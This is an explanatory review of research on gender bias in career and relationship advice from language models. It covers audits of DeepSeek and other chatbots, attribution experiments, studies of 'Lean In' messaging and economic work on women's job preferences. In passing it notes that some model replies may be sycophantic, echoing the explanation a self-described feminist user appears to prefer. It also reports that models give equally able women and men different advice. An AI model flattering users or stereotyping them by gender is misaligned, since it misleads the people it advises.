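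A model can also help people without telling them to leave a relationship. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a set of tests for advice, includes a question from a parent of two who has fought with their partner every day for six months and asks whether to try couples therapy or separate. A reply fails if it says only that both options have merit and that the decision is personal. A good reply has to offer ways to decide, such as considering whether the conflicts follow a pattern the couple could fix and whether there is abuse or contempt.

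### Whose side the models take

Experiments that change the user's gender show that models are gentler with women, at least when the user is in the wrong. In *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,298 scenarios in which the user admits to bad behaviour, and sent each to ten recent models, once with the user as a man and once as a woman. In the scenarios about couples, users had, for example, controlled their partner's money, invaded their partner's privacy or interfered with their partner's life plans.

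In these scenarios, the models put all the blame on male users 23 percentage points more often than on female users. GPT-5.4, for example, did so for 90% of men and 68% of women. Women got more sympathy and more therapeutic language. Part of this difference may be due to the victim's gender, because every couple was a man and a woman. In scenarios about public conflicts, where only the user's gender was stated, the gap in full blame was about 6 points.

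Gentler treatment isn't always an advantage. A woman who reads her boyfriend's messages may learn more from a reply that plainly says this is wrong than from one about her insecurity. The experiment also doesn't show how models respond to women whom someone else has wronged, since the user was always at fault.

The evidence on other kinds of conflict is weak. According to LLYC, models gave young women emotional validation in 25% of cases of pain or conflict, while 12% of replies to young men facing similar family tension advised them to protect themselves legally, such as by documenting everything in writing. Two RedNote users similarly complained that DeepSeek told women to give a partner space and men to collect evidence. But LLYC does not report how often women got the legal advice, and some of its fictional users had no counterpart of the other gender.

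Earlier models also tended to side with women. In 2024, Levy, Adler and colleagues had 13 models decide who was right in 29 kinds of marital dispute (*Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*). In one, a spouse insists that the other stay at home with the children, and the other wants the option to work. When the dispute was between a woman and a man, every model chose the woman more often, in 55% to 82% of cases (calculated from the published bias scores). Newer models have replaced nearly all of these, but bias in a woman's favour can coexist with traditional expectations. A model might back a wife who wants to work and still treat her as the main carer.

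### Whether to marry, have children or go back to work

No published audit seems to have compared the advice that models give otherwise identical women and men on when to marry, whether to remain childless or how to return to work after a child. The closest evidence on marriage and childlessness comes from *Purdah and Patriarchy* (Rinki, Raj and colleagues, 2025). Purdah is a set of practices that restrict women's visibility and social roles. The researchers had mT0-xxl, an older open model, write 100,800 to-do lists, stories and descriptions of hobbies in ten South Asian languages. The characters were Hindu or Muslim women and men who were married, single, divorced or widowed and had no children, one child or many.

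The researchers translated the texts into English and searched them for 923 terms, which they had compiled largely from research on gender norms in the region. The stories portrayed marriage as the happy state. Stories about married Hindu men were associated with words such as "love" and "happy", those about single men with "lonely", and those about divorced and widowed women with "lose" and "home". The gender difference was sharpest in the to-do lists. Women's lists featured "clean", "chore" and "housewife", and "housewife" was prominent for Hindu women whether or not they were married. Men's lists were only weakly associated with "responsibility".

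The stories did not consistently portray childless characters more negatively. Loneliness was more typical of men without children, while the word "isolate" was typical of single Muslim mothers. The method could find only terms already on the researchers' list, and portraying a bachelor as lonely is not the same as advising him to marry. A to-do list is closer to advice because it proposes how someone should spend the day.

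Tests in English can't replace tests in other languages. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, put 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family to eight models in 13 languages. They compared answers written in, for example, Korean with English answers written in the persona of a native Korean speaker. The English answers were less concrete and more often favoured confronting the other person. A researcher who wants to know what advice Korean women get from models about marriage therefore has to ask in Korean. Won and Hu did not vary the user's gender.

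The evidence on work after children is little more than one example. *Acmite* (2026), a paper about reducing gender bias, includes a prompt in which a husband and wife receive equally attractive promotions in different cities and have to think about childcare. An unmodified model continued the story by moving the husband to the new city for his job and keeping the wife where they lived, perhaps with a nanny. The continuation didn't mention her promotion again. A single continuation can't show whether the model tends to respond this way.

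## Does the advice explain women's difficulties by the person or by society?

The advice does both, and researchers have criticized models for each. When women asked DeepSeek how to live, most of its replies presented progress as a matter of the women's own effort. In interviews about inequality, several chatbots attributed the differences between groups to institutions and history. The type of question may explain much of this contrast, but no published study seems to have tested that directly.

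Zhang and colleagues object that DeepSeek's plan for winning a promotion leaves out discrimination in promotion decisions. LLYC, the consultancy that tested advice to young people, makes the opposite complaint, that models politicize personal conflicts when the user is a woman. LLYC reports that in 33% of certain replies to women, the models avoided practical solutions and blamed the problem on social structure or patriarchy. It compares this with 22% for men, whose problems it says the models blamed on men's own roles.

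### Where LLYC's figures come from

The two percentages are not comparable. The men's figure matches one in a chart that covers only male characters: a young incel, a man accused of harassment, a single father, a divorced victim of domestic violence and a man in conflict with a partner. These men are among the characters with no counterpart of the other gender, for whom LLYC collected 954 replies. LLYC does not state the base for the women's 33%, but the figure probably comes from the female characters in the same group, who include a feminist and a victim of gender violence. A model has good reason to respond differently to a woman who has been attacked and a man accused of harassment.

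The 22% may not measure blame. Its label in the chart is "parental stereotypes, lack of trust", which would fit replies that doubt whether a single father can look after his children. The chart's six percentages also add up to 101, so they are probably shares of the biased passages that LLYC found, not of all replies. If only one reply in ten contained such a passage, 22% of the passages would be about 2% of the replies. The four figures that LLYC gives for women add up to 142, so it must have counted those differently.

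In the passages quoted in the report, models do sometimes mention social causes. One reply said that men do not typically face the same barriers, and another warned that a husband might feel like less of a man if he wasn't the main earner. Whether this is a fault depends on the case. A woman whose partner has hit her may need to hear that violence against women is common and that she didn't cause it, as long as the reply also says where to get help. If a woman's partner has forgotten her birthday, patriarchy is unlikely to be the reason. Some of the replies that cite social causes may also be sycophantic, since a user who introduces herself as a feminist has indicated which explanation she prefers.

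Elsewhere in its report, LLYC makes the same criticism as Zhang and colleagues. It says that models treat it as normal for women to carry the mental and practical load of running a home, and that they obscure a structural barrier, women's lack of time. It also lists ambiguous answers to structural problems among the models' remaining weaknesses.

LLYC has somewhat better evidence that models tell men to change themselves. It asked about gaining acceptance from others for both sexes, and the models advised young men six times as often as young women to listen better, understand others and show more empathy. They advised young women three times as often as young men to seek support from other people. But advice to listen more doesn't necessarily imply that poor listening caused the problem.

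### How models explain one person's success or failure

In psychology, attribution is the way people assign causes to events. These causes can be internal to the person, such as effort and ability, or external, such as luck and the difficulty of a task. *Talent or Luck?* (Raj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models attribute the same outcome to different causes depending on who experiences it.

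Each prompt described a success or a failure, such as winning a national maths competition or failing a final exam, and the model chose between effort, ability, task difficulty and luck. The researchers built about 140,000 prompts from 400 templates covering ten areas, including education, work and sport. First names indicated gender, and the prompts also stated a nationality, race or religion. The researchers then used the probabilities that a model gave the four options to calculate a score:

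d = (p_effort + p_ability) − (p_difficulty + p_luck)

Suppose a model explains a woman's failed exam with probabilities of 0.5 for low effort, 0.2 for low ability, 0.2 for a difficult exam and 0.1 for bad luck. Her score is the total for effort and ability minus the total for difficulty and luck, which is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the model gives a man who failed the same exam 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, his score is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the model places more blame on the woman than on the man. For a success, the same scores would mean that it gives her more credit.

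The largest differences were between women and men, but they weren't all in the same direction. Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women received more internal explanations than men from the same groups, while White and Black men received mostly external ones. With Aya Expanse 8B, the smallest of the three main models, the gender gap varied in direction as well as size. When a prompt included both a man and a woman, the result depended on their race and religion. For example, models attributed success to luck or an easy task more often for Middle Eastern and East Asian men than for Hispanic women.

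Raj and colleagues conclude that language models give marginalized groups less credit for success and more blame for failure. The gender results are too mixed to show this for women as a whole, and the paper's text gives no overall figure for the gap between women and men.

The test's two external explanations, a difficult task and bad luck, also leave out structural causes. Suppose a firm passes over Emily for promotion because it assumes that mothers will leave early. A model taking the test could not explain this correctly, because its only other options are low effort and low ability. One of the failure prompts states that a woman "was passed over for a promotion due to underperformance", which gives an individual cause before the model chooses. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that four fixed options may miss other kinds of explanation, and plan to study open-ended answers.

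Changing a phrase like "James, a British" to "James, who is British" also changed which option Llama 3.3 70B picked in 1% to 20% of cases, depending on the nationality and the area of life. Small differences between groups may therefore not be stable.

Among three Llama models, the smallest explained results more by luck and difficulty, and the largest more by effort and ability. The two larger models in the main test also chose effort most often. If capable models tend to explain anybody's results by effort, DeepSeek may recommend discipline to men just as often as to women. But three open models that are now well behind the best ones are too little evidence to settle this.

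### How chatbots explain gaps between groups

In *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation*, Dunivin, Han and Bollenbacher (2026) interviewed five chatbots through their public websites in November 2024. The chatbots gave far more structural explanations when the interviewer asked about groups in society. The researchers use "bias negotiation" to mean deciding when a person's gender, race or other identity is relevant to an answer, how much weight it deserves and how to justify that. They contrast this with bias mitigation, which measures unwanted differences in a model's output and tries to suppress them.

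GPT-4o attributed pay gaps and the shortage of women in leadership to patriarchal systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cited research in which teachers, often without noticing, gave boys harder questions and more time to speak. Claude 3 Opus wrote that differences in school results and careers often reflect discrimination more than ability. Llama 3.1 attributed a personal trait, low confidence, to social conditions. It described how members of marginalized groups can absorb negative stereotypes and come to doubt themselves.

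Dunivin and colleagues report that such explanations came up repeatedly without any explicit prompt about social structure or historical injustice. But the interviewer had already pointed towards society by proposing at the start to discuss how "sociocultural schemas" (shared cultural ideas about roles and groups) influence human behaviour. The interviewer also pressed the models on their answers. Claude 3 Opus at first declined to focus on group membership because each person is unique, and accepted gender as useful context only after further questions. A woman who asks for career advice and doesn't press the point might get only the first response.

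In the interviews, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also suggested that knowing how discrimination works in a field could help it discuss strategies for hostile workplaces during career planning. Dunivin and colleagues note that the models' suggestions were hypothetical, and they did not test whether the models would follow them when a real user asked for help. They also found that models sometimes fell back on general statements about fairness, or applied a principle in one scenario and dropped it in the next. Newer versions have since replaced all five chatbots.

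### Explanations and plans

The findings would be consistent if models attributed difficulties to society when asked why something happens, and to the individual when asked what to do. Zhang and colleagues coded only DeepSeek replies to requests for plans, leaving out the 98 posts in which users wanted to understand something. Dunivin and colleagues asked for views about society and received them. A plan lists things for the reader to do, so a reply can omit a biased manager and still look complete.

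Some of the evidence fits this less well. DeepSeek questioned existing norms in about a fifth of the goals it gave, even though the users had asked how to improve their lives. The larger models in *Talent or Luck?* still favoured effort when they had to explain an outcome, but the test didn't offer a structural explanation as an option.

The distinction between questions about groups and questions about individuals may be more important. A model can draw on decades of research about averages to explain why women earn less than men. But when a user asks why she didn't get a promotion, the model has no information about her firm or how hard she worked, so an individual explanation is no safer a guess than a structural one.

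Part of the contrast may come from differences between the models. In the interviews, DeepSeek's DeepThink-R1 emphasized systemic inequality less than the other chatbots and connected it less readily to history. The RedNote replies were also in Chinese and came from a platform where users have reasons to avoid political subjects. The studies differed in language, country and model as well as in the type of question, so the published results don't show how much each contributed.

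An audit experiment could do so by keeping the situation the same and varying only the question:

| | Request for an explanation | Request for a plan |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Why did my firm pass me over for promotion? | What should I do to get promoted next time? |
| A group | Why do women at my firm get fewer promotions? | What should women at my firm do to get more promotions? |

Researchers would ask the same model each question many times, repeat the test with men, and record whether each reply named an institutional cause and whether it suggested something the user could do. If institutional causes appeared mainly in the left-hand column, the type of request would explain the conflict. If they appeared mainly in the bottom row, the difference between groups and individuals would matter more.

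### The case against self-optimisation

The criticism of DeepSeek's advice draws on an older feminist argument. In 2007 the sociologist Rosalind Gill described a "postfeminist" media culture that combines talk of choice and empowerment with pressure on women to constantly monitor, discipline and improve themselves. Gill and Shani Orgad later criticized "confidence culture", in which employers, magazines and apps encourage women to overcome self-doubt while the conditions that produce it stay the same.

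In 2014, the feminist scholar Catherine Rottenberg gave a related account of what she called neoliberal feminism. "Neoliberal" here means treating a person as a small business that must invest in itself and is responsible for its own losses. This kind of feminism is aimed at a woman who knows that women and men are unequal but accepts full responsibility for her own well-being and for balancing work with family. One of Rottenberg's main examples was *Lean In*, the 2013 bestseller by Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer. Sandberg argued that women hold themselves back and advised them to take more risks and be more confident at work.

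Critics also object to how the meaning of "empowerment" has changed. *Burdened and Blamed* (Desgrosseilliers and Stinson, 2023) explains that the word originally meant a shift of power between groups but has come to mean a feeling of power. Under the older meaning, a woman who finishes a confidence course and returns to the same job under the same rules has gained very little power.

Zhang and colleagues apply this argument to DeepSeek. They fear that when advice presents inequality as a personal responsibility, the anger that might lead women to challenge their conditions turns into self-blame. Self-optimisation could plausibly do harm in this way, but they analysed posts and comments and did not measure whether readers blamed themselves more.

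Advice to improve oneself may also fail. In *Why we should stop trying to fix women*, Ryan and Morgenroth (2024) review research on workplace programmes that aim to change women. They report that many of these programmes have no clear evidence base and rely on stereotypes about what women lack. They add that the programmes make women responsible for inequality and do not address its structural causes. A chatbot that recommends assertiveness to every woman could also be relying on a stereotype, because it has no information about whether a particular woman lacks assertiveness.

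### The case for advice that one person can use

The usual defence of advice that focuses on the person is that an adviser can suggest only what the person asking can do. If a woman has a performance review on Thursday, telling her only that promotion is biased doesn't help her prepare. LLYC makes this complaint about replies that explain women's difficulties by society, and it would be fair for any reply that really did say nothing more.

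Some feminist researchers also defend working within unfair conditions. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Sultana and others on "design within a patriarchal society", an approach in which technology sometimes has to accommodate oppressive arrangements, though the long-term aim is to change them. Advice to adapt can be right for now, even for a woman who wants the arrangement to end. If her husband's family controls the money, for example, she may be safer saving discreetly than confronting them.

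Blaming society too quickly is also risky, because an adviser hears only one side of the story. If a woman didn't get a promotion because the successful candidate had ten more years of experience, a reply that blames sexism could lead her to make a complaint she will lose, or to ignore a gap in her experience that she could fill.

Quartz's *All career advice for women is a form of gaslighting* argues that a sexist culture is beyond any individual's control, and that society needs fixing, not how women ask for money or what they wear. That goes too far as a guide to giving advice. If a firm grants raises only to people who ask, a woman who asks has a better chance of getting one than a woman who doesn't, however unfair the system is.

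The reply does justify limiting a plan to actions an individual woman can take, but those actions don't have to be improvements to herself. She can ask for the promotion criteria in writing, find out what colleagues earn, contact a union, make a formal complaint or look for a fairer employer. The reply also doesn't justify leaving out the cause of her difficulties, just as a doctor who prescribes an inhaler can still tell the patient that damp in the flat is making the asthma worse.

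The Institute for Gender and the Economy's *How women's empowerment messaging may impede gender equality* suggests that when a message tells people how they can solve a problem, readers may conclude that those people caused it. If so, a plan made up entirely of self-improvement could imply that the reader is at fault.

### What "Lean In" messages do to people's views

Six studies in *Lean in messages increase attributions of women's responsibility for gender inequality* (Kim, Fitzsimons and Kay, 2018) tested the effects of messages, like those in Sandberg's book, that women can overcome inequality at work by removing "internal barriers" such as a lack of confidence or ambition. People who received these messages saw women as more able to solve workplace inequality, as the messages' supporters would want. But they also held women more responsible for solving it and, more troublingly, for creating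 it.

In one of the studies, Kim and colleagues presented a specific workplace problem. People who had seen an empowerment message were more likely to prefer measures that would change the women over measures that would change the system. A manager with that preference might choose confidence training for women over a review of how the firm promotes people.

Desgrosseilliers and Stinson, a Canadian team, repeated the test with different material, a video in which the Canadian Armed Forces celebrated "the individual women who blazed a trail" and presented the restrictions on women as having ended. In the first experiment, 221 Canadian women read a short text about inequality in the forces, where women made up 16% of personnel and held fewer than 9% of the top positions. The researchers then randomly assigned 69 of them to watch the empowerment video, 75 to watch an ordinary video about military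 work, and 77 to watch nothing. A second, preregistered experiment brought the total to 812 participants.

In the replication, the video made people feel more strongly that women should solve inequality in the forces. The evidence that it increased blame is weaker, because the effect was only indirect. People who felt more strongly that women should solve the inequality also blamed women more for causing it. The researchers assigned the video at random, but they did not assign these feelings, so the link between them and blame is a correlation.

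These messages may also affect whether women act together. *'Lean in' messages can lower women's motivation to protest gender inequality* (2024) reports that such messages can make women less motivated to protest against inequality. The finding concerns motivation rather than actual protest, but it is relevant to DeepSeek, which almost never suggested collective action.

None of this research involved chatbots. The participants received general messages about women, but a woman who consults a chatbot has asked for help with her own life and may read the reply differently. She might take a plan as encouragement and never think about who is to blame. Many of DeepSeek's replies share the two features that Desgrosseilliers and Stinson use to define empowerment messages, a focus on individual action and an optimistic view of the future. The promotion plan with its 70% pay rise has both. The reply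 that called poverty an "Original Sin" focuses on individual action without the optimism, and openly blames the reader. An experiment could give women either one of these plans or a plan that also mentions discrimination, and then ask why they think women at their firm earn less.

### Naming the barrier and giving a means against it

In two of their studies, Kim and colleagues also tested messages explaining that women's internal barriers are caused by external ones. A woman may hesitate to speak in meetings, for example, because people have talked over her for years. Messages with this explanation had a weaker effect on how much responsibility people assigned to women. The explanation could be added without changing the advice to speak up.

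A reply that explains a barrier also needs to give the reader some way to deal with it, and LLYC objects to replies that don't. Zhang and colleagues object to replies that suggest ways to act but never mention the barrier. Dunivin and colleagues describe two similar risks in general terms. A model causes harm by omission when it ignores someone's identity and misses a constraint that affects her, and harm by invocation when it brings up her identity and stereotypes or excludes her as a result. They propose that a model should mention discrimination or unequal power when doing so changes what a competent adviser would recommend.

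Suppose a woman has twice failed to get a promotion, and both times the firm chose a man who had worked there for less time. A good reply could say that the pattern might reflect bias, a rule that rewards people who stay late, or a real gap in her experience, and that she can try to find out which. Telling her to earn another certificate would assume that the problem was her qualifications, and telling her the firm was sexist would assume that it was bias and give her no next step. She could instead ask for the criteria in writing, compare her record with them, and ask her manager what would have changed the decision. If the criteria require a certificate, she should get it. If she meets them all, she could keep a record of what happened, look for a senior colleague to support her, talk to other women who have applied, and get advice on a formal complaint before any deadline passes.

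A woman can take each of these steps by herself, and the plan doesn't depend on the model being right about the cause. It would also suit a man whose firm passes him over because he leaves at five to collect his children. DeepSeek gave this kind of advice only under strategic resistance, the rarest of its three routes.

ChatGPT, like DeepSeek, sometimes offers encouragement on its own. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research by Sudajit-apa in which ChatGPT wrote 40 "life-changing" articles. The articles presented women as powerful and independent but rarely explained concretely how they had succeeded, so a reader who wants the same life would seldom learn what obstacles these women faced or how they overcame them.

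Sometimes one person has no good way to overcome a barrier alone. If every nursery within an hour's travel has a two-year waiting list, better planning won't get a mother a place. A reply can still make clear that the shortage isn't her failure, describe the options that remain, such as sharing a childminder or asking for different hours, and mention that parents elsewhere have pressed employers or councils together. Whether she should try that depends on where she lives. In some countries it would mainly take up a few evenings, while in others organizing in public could draw the attention of the police.

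## Is gendered advice a stereotype or a fair guess at what women want?

Gendered advice can be both. On average, women value flexible work more than men do, so ranking remote work higher for a woman has some basis. But the difference is modest in most studies, often shrinks when women learn what flexibility costs them, and doesn't justify telling a woman to ask for less money. Human advisers also treat women and men differently, and no published study seems to have tested whether models are better or worse than they are.

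### The case for using the average

Suppose Emily asks a chatbot what to negotiate in a new job and gives only her name, qualifications and job title. The model has to list something first. Suppose 60% of women in her position care more about flexible hours than about stock options, compared with 40% of men. A model that lists flexible hours first for women and stock options first for men will suit 60% of its users. If it ignores gender and lists flexible hours first for everyone, it will suit 60% of the women but only 40% of the men, or half of all users if there are as many women as men.

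Ignoring gender is not neutral either, because the model still has to rely on some average. For example, in *Contaminated Collaboration*, the assistant with neutral instructions wrote in a stereotypically male way for everyone. If a model's default is close to what men want, advice that ignores gender could serve women worse. Born and colleagues, who ran the negotiation audit, acknowledge that the models may be predicting real differences in preferences, and that any of the terms the models recommended could suit a particular woman.

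This defence is more convincing for the order of a list than for the suggested salary. Wanting flexible hours doesn't mean wanting less pay for the same job. *Job Search, Job Amenities, and the Gender Pay Gap* (Faberman, Mueller and Şahin, 2026) found that the lowest pay US women say they would accept, their reservation wage, is about 20% below men's. But that minimum is a poor guide to what Emily should ask for, because her adviser is supposed to help her get more.

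### How large the difference in preferences is

Economists measure these preferences by asking people to choose between jobs that differ in pay and conditions. From the choices they calculate how much pay people would give up for a condition such as working from home. Kesternich, Van Damme and Ye (2024), in *Job Amenities and the Gender Pension Gap*, collect several earlier estimates for working from home:

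| Country | Share of pay women would give up | Share of pay men would give up |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5% | 3% |
| Germany | 6% | 5% |
| Netherlands | 7.5% | 4.9% |

On a salary of $100,000, the US figures equal about $5,000 for women and $3,000 for men. Other estimates of the gap vary widely. Faberman and colleagues use a figure of about 11% for how much more women than men value job conditions overall. In Kesternich and colleagues' own Dutch experiments, women valued the conditions they wanted about twice as highly as men did, relative to pay. *Gender Disparities in Valuing Remote and Hybrid Work in Latin America*, which covers five countries, estimates that women value hybrid work 62.5% more than men do.

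People also act on these preferences. For *Gender differences in preferences for flexible work hours*, Banerjee, Bharati and colleagues (2025) advertised 320 jobs on an online freelancing platform, varying only flexibility and pay. Both sexes preferred flexible jobs, and women responded to flexibility more strongly.

How much women's job preferences differ from men's depends on the working condition and on the woman. Datta Gupta, Gallen and colleagues surveyed nearly 1,000 people in Denmark for *Workplace Amenities and the Gender Pay Gap*. Women and men wanted the same things, but women would give up more pay to avoid evening and on-call work and to work near home. Women did not value choosing their own hours much more than men did. Mothers cared more than women without children about avoiding evening and on-call work, but no more about working from home. An average for all women may therefore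 be a poor guess at what a childless 35-year-old wants.

It is hard to say whether the models exaggerate the real gap. In the Dutch experiments, men who had received no extra information chose the better-paid job 67% to 69% of the time, and women 52% to 53%. Men's odds of choosing the better pay were about twice women's, a larger gap than in the models' rankings of salary increases. By contrast, *Screening Women Out?* (Jalal, 2026), a study of job seekers in Pakistan, found that women were only 7 percentage points more likely than men to prefer remote jobs, while the models' ranking of remote work implied a gap of about 20 points. These comparisons are very rough because the countries and tasks differ.

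The 500 adults in the audit rated which of its 25 employment terms go with breadwinners and caregivers, but did not say which terms they wanted. Their ratings therefore can't show whether the models guessed accurately or repeated a stereotype. A proper test would ask US managers and consultants to rank the terms for themselves.

### The objection to an accurate average

Born and colleagues argue that applying a group average to someone who has revealed nothing about her preferences is statistical discrimination, even if the average is right. This is a moral objection, so a better survey of women's preferences could not refute it. The main concern is for women whose preferences differ from the average. Dutch women chose the better-paid job slightly more than half the time, so advice that always put flexibility first would often miss what they wanted. Emily also has no way of knowing that her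 name affected the list.

A chatbot has less reason than a doctor to rely on averages about women, because Emily can tell it what she wants from a job. Defenders of gendered advice can point out that people accept such averages elsewhere, as when doctors routinely offer breast screening to women and not to men. But doctors are open about using the patient's sex, the difference in risk is enormous, and a patient can't tell them whether she has an undetected tumour.

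The average is therefore easiest to defend as a starting point that a model drops once the user says more, but models may not always drop it. When Shailya and colleagues described students with a strong engineering background, the small models they tested still gave women many suggestions to study social policy.

### Preferences formed under pressure

Another reply is that women's preferences partly reflect the care they expect to provide and the penalties they expect for providing it. In Datta Gupta and colleagues' Danish data, the share of women working evenings fell by 12 percentage points, from about 50%, after a first child, and the share working long hours halved. Men's working patterns barely changed. This fits the view that women want flexibility because they do most of the childcare, but it can't show how many would have chosen that division freely.

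The moral part of the reply is that if women ask for flexibility because they expect to look after the children, and models learn from this to recommend flexibility to women, the advice helps preserve the division of childcare that produced the preference.

Giving women what they want can also widen the pay gap. Faberman and colleagues used a mathematical model of the US job market to simulate remote work becoming cheaper for firms to provide. The employment gap narrowed because more jobs became acceptable to women, but the pay gap grew as women moved further towards jobs with good conditions and men towards more productive firms.

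A defender of gendered advice can answer that a mother whose partner won't collect the children has to leave work at five, however that arrangement came about, and that an adviser who ignored this would be sacrificing her interests to a social goal. This argument is strong when a woman has mentioned her children, but weaker for Emily, who hasn't mentioned any and may never have them, because the model would be basing her career advice on other women's constraints.

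### What happens when women can see the cost

Preferences also change with information. Born and colleagues write that women's and men's preferences for family-friendly terms differ less when the long-term cost in pay becomes prominent. They cite Jalal's study, but it tested something slightly different, the effect of stating a salary in job adverts at all.

Jalal's experiment covered 20,088 jobs at 8,906 firms on Pakistan's largest job platform. Firms had to state the pay in some adverts and could choose whether to state it in others. Large firms there tend to pay more, but they are less likely to state the pay or to offer flexible work. When adverts had to include pay, applications to large firms rose by 95% among women and 59% among men, although the pay and conditions at those firms had not changed.

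When adverts gave no salary, remote jobs attracted 167% more applications from women than other jobs did. Stating the salary reduced this advantage by 82 percentage points. Jalal concludes that women turn to flexibility when they can't see the pay, not because they prefer it to pay.

In a policy brief on the same research, Jalal (2026) adds that preferences could explain the whole pay gap only if women valued family-friendly conditions at about 30% of their pay, and that in experiments they valued them at 8% at most. Some estimates are higher, such as one from an experiment by Kesternich and colleagues in which Dutch women valued complete freedom over their schedule at 14.8% of pay, but that is still only about half of the 30% required.

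Kesternich and colleagues tested whether considering long-term costs affects job choices, in two experiments with 2,259 and 3,868 people. Before choosing between jobs, some participants estimated how much pension they would lose if they earned €250 a month less until they retired. Others made the estimate and also learned the correct figure. A control group did neither.

- In the first experiment, thinking about the pension reduced women's valuation of flexibility and similar conditions by 39% on average. Women who then learned the correct monthly loss valued these conditions about as much as the control group, probably because many had feared a larger loss.
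- The second experiment also covered the total loss over retirement, which women put at €4,742 on average when it was really about €21,000. Their valuation fell by 13% after they made the estimate and by 23% if they also learned the answer.

Men barely reacted in either experiment. The results for women are not entirely consistent, and many of the individual changes were not statistically significant. The jobs were also hypothetical, but a Swiss field experiment suggests that such information can affect real decisions. In *(Not) Thinking about the Future*, Costa-Ramón, Slotwinski and colleagues told mothers who taught part-time what shorter hours would cost them in the long run. In an earlier version of the paper, Costa-Ramón and Schaede report that mothers who had been unaware of these costs were working 7% more hours a year later.

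Information about costs can also change the advice people give. In an online experiment, Davoli and Backes-Gellner told some participants how part-time work affects a pension. Those participants were 22 percentage points more likely than the others to suggest longer hours to a hypothetical mother who was looking for a job.

Dutch women who had learned the total pension loss would still give up 4.4% of their pay to work from home, down from 7%. A defender of gendered advice can argue that the preference survives, and the sensible response might be to explain the cost and let each woman decide. But if women need that explanation, their past choices are an unreliable guide to what they want. A model that learned from choices women made without knowing the cost would overestimate how much they want flexibility.

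### How human advisers treat women and men

Professionals also give women different career advice. For *Informed Choices*, Gallen and Wasserman (2026) had US college students write to about 10,000 people working in finance, law, data science and management consulting. The researchers randomly assigned each professional a question and a female or male student, whose profile showed little beyond a name and a course of study. About half of the messages asked about the pros and cons of the career, and the rest asked something specific, such as whether work-life balance was a concern.

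Women and men were about equally likely to get a reply to the general question. Professionals mentioned work-life balance in 6.7% of their replies to men and 15.4% of their replies to women. Only about 350 professionals replied and about 40 of them mentioned the subject, so the size of the gap is uncertain. When students asked about work-life balance specifically, women were 28% more likely than men to get an answer.

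In a survey at the same university, women said they would spend 10% of a 15-minute conversation with a professional on work-life balance, and men said 14%. The professionals were therefore not simply giving women what they wanted. Women may value flexibility more than men do and still want to use the conversation for something else.

Gallen and Wasserman then asked more than 2,500 US graduates to imagine telling a job applicant, Emily or Ethan, about a job with very long hours. When participants had no other information, they gave the hours about the same amount of time with either applicant. Those who learned that applicants like Ethan cared a lot about hours gave the subject more time with him, but those who learned that applicants like Emily cared little about hours did not give it less time with her.

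Gallen and Wasserman interpret this as partly paternalism, in which advisers respond to what they think a young woman will or should want later. Advisers may also have been reluctant to drop an important subject, since only Emily's information called for dropping one. Paternalistic advice may still be useful, because an older professional may foresee something a student doesn't. Gallen and Wasserman cite research showing that women underestimate how much motherhood will affect their employment.

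To measure the effect on career plans, the researchers showed more than 400 students a description of management consulting, with or without a passage about its long hours and travel. With the passage included, women's stated chance of attending a workshop on entering the field was nearly 9 percentage points lower, and their chance of choosing a top firm over a smaller one with lower pay and shorter hours was almost 10 points lower. The passage affected men less, particularly in their choice of firm.

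Gallen and Wasserman also estimate how seven conversations with professionals would change a student's view of a job. They multiply the number of conversations that would mention work-life balance by the hours each mention adds to the working week the student expects, and by the share of pay the student would give up to avoid an extra hour.

- For women: 0.97 × 10.31 hours × 1.31% = 13.1% of pay
- For men: 0.47 × 9.37 hours × 0.78% = 3.4% of pay

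The average woman would therefore view the job as if it paid 13.1% less, and the average man as if it paid 3.4% less. Part of the difference comes from women's stronger dislike of long hours. If men heard about work-life balance as often as women did, the reduction for men would still be only about 7%. These figures are calculated from stated intentions, so they do not show how many women chose a different career.

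### When the adviser has no bias

An adviser can give women less ambitious advice without having any preconception about them. In *Gender Differences in Self-Promotion and Career Advice* (Megalokonomou, Silva-Goncalves and van Veldhuizen, 2026), 175 women and 175 men in the UK took a maths and science quiz and assessed their own performance. Another 1,750 people read these assessments and advised each person which of two further quizzes to take. One paid £2 for at least eight correct answers, and the other paid £1 for at least five.

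Advisers recommended the more ambitious quiz to 31% of the women and 44% of the men, a gap of 12 percentage points before rounding. The women had described their performance less favourably than men with the same score, and the gap in advice disappeared among people with similar self-assessments. The advisers accepted these self-assessments without adjusting for the difference, which put women at a disadvantage.

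Some advisers first read that research shows men tend to be more confident than women with similar abilities. These advisers recommended the ambitious quiz to 47% of women and 37% of men, reversing the gap. They may have overcorrected, since the men had scored about one point higher on average.

A chatbot that relies on what each user says may still give different advice to equally able women and men. If a woman writes that she is "fairly good" at statistics and an equally able man writes that he is "excellent", a model that takes both descriptions at face value may give him the bolder advice. An audit that sends identical prompts would miss this. Choukhmane and colleagues likewise traced most of the gap in investment advice to differences in what women and men wrote.

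### Are models worse than the people they replace?

No published study seems to have asked models and human advisers for the same career or life advice and compared how each treats women and men. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest, but it compares models' ratings of students with biases that earlier research found in people. The models had lower expectations of low-income students, as teachers do. But in college counselling, they rated African American students more favourably than a student whose background was unspecified, while research has found that people underestimate African American students.

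A rough comparison suggests that models and professionals may differ less than expected. In Gallen and Wasserman's experiment, the odds that a reply mentioned work-life balance were about 2.5 times as high for women as for men. The largest odds ratio in the negotiation audit was 2.32, for remote work. But the professionals chose whether to mention a subject, while the models had to rank a fixed list, so the similar ratios don't show that the two are equally biased.

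A student who writes to seven professionals may hear seven different opinions, and one professional may encourage her to ignore the others. If she asks the same chatbot seven times, any slant in the model is likely to affect all seven answers. But only about one in ten professionals answered the general question, and many women don't know anyone to ask, so their alternative to a slightly slanted chatbot may be no advice at all.

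### Where the pattern comes from

Gendered advice may come from the training text. Born and colleagues cite a 2025 *Nature* article by Guilbeault and colleagues on distorted portrayals of age and gender in online media and language models. In that research, ChatGPT made women younger and less experienced in the résumés it wrote. A model could similarly learn to connect women with parental leave because people often write about the two together.

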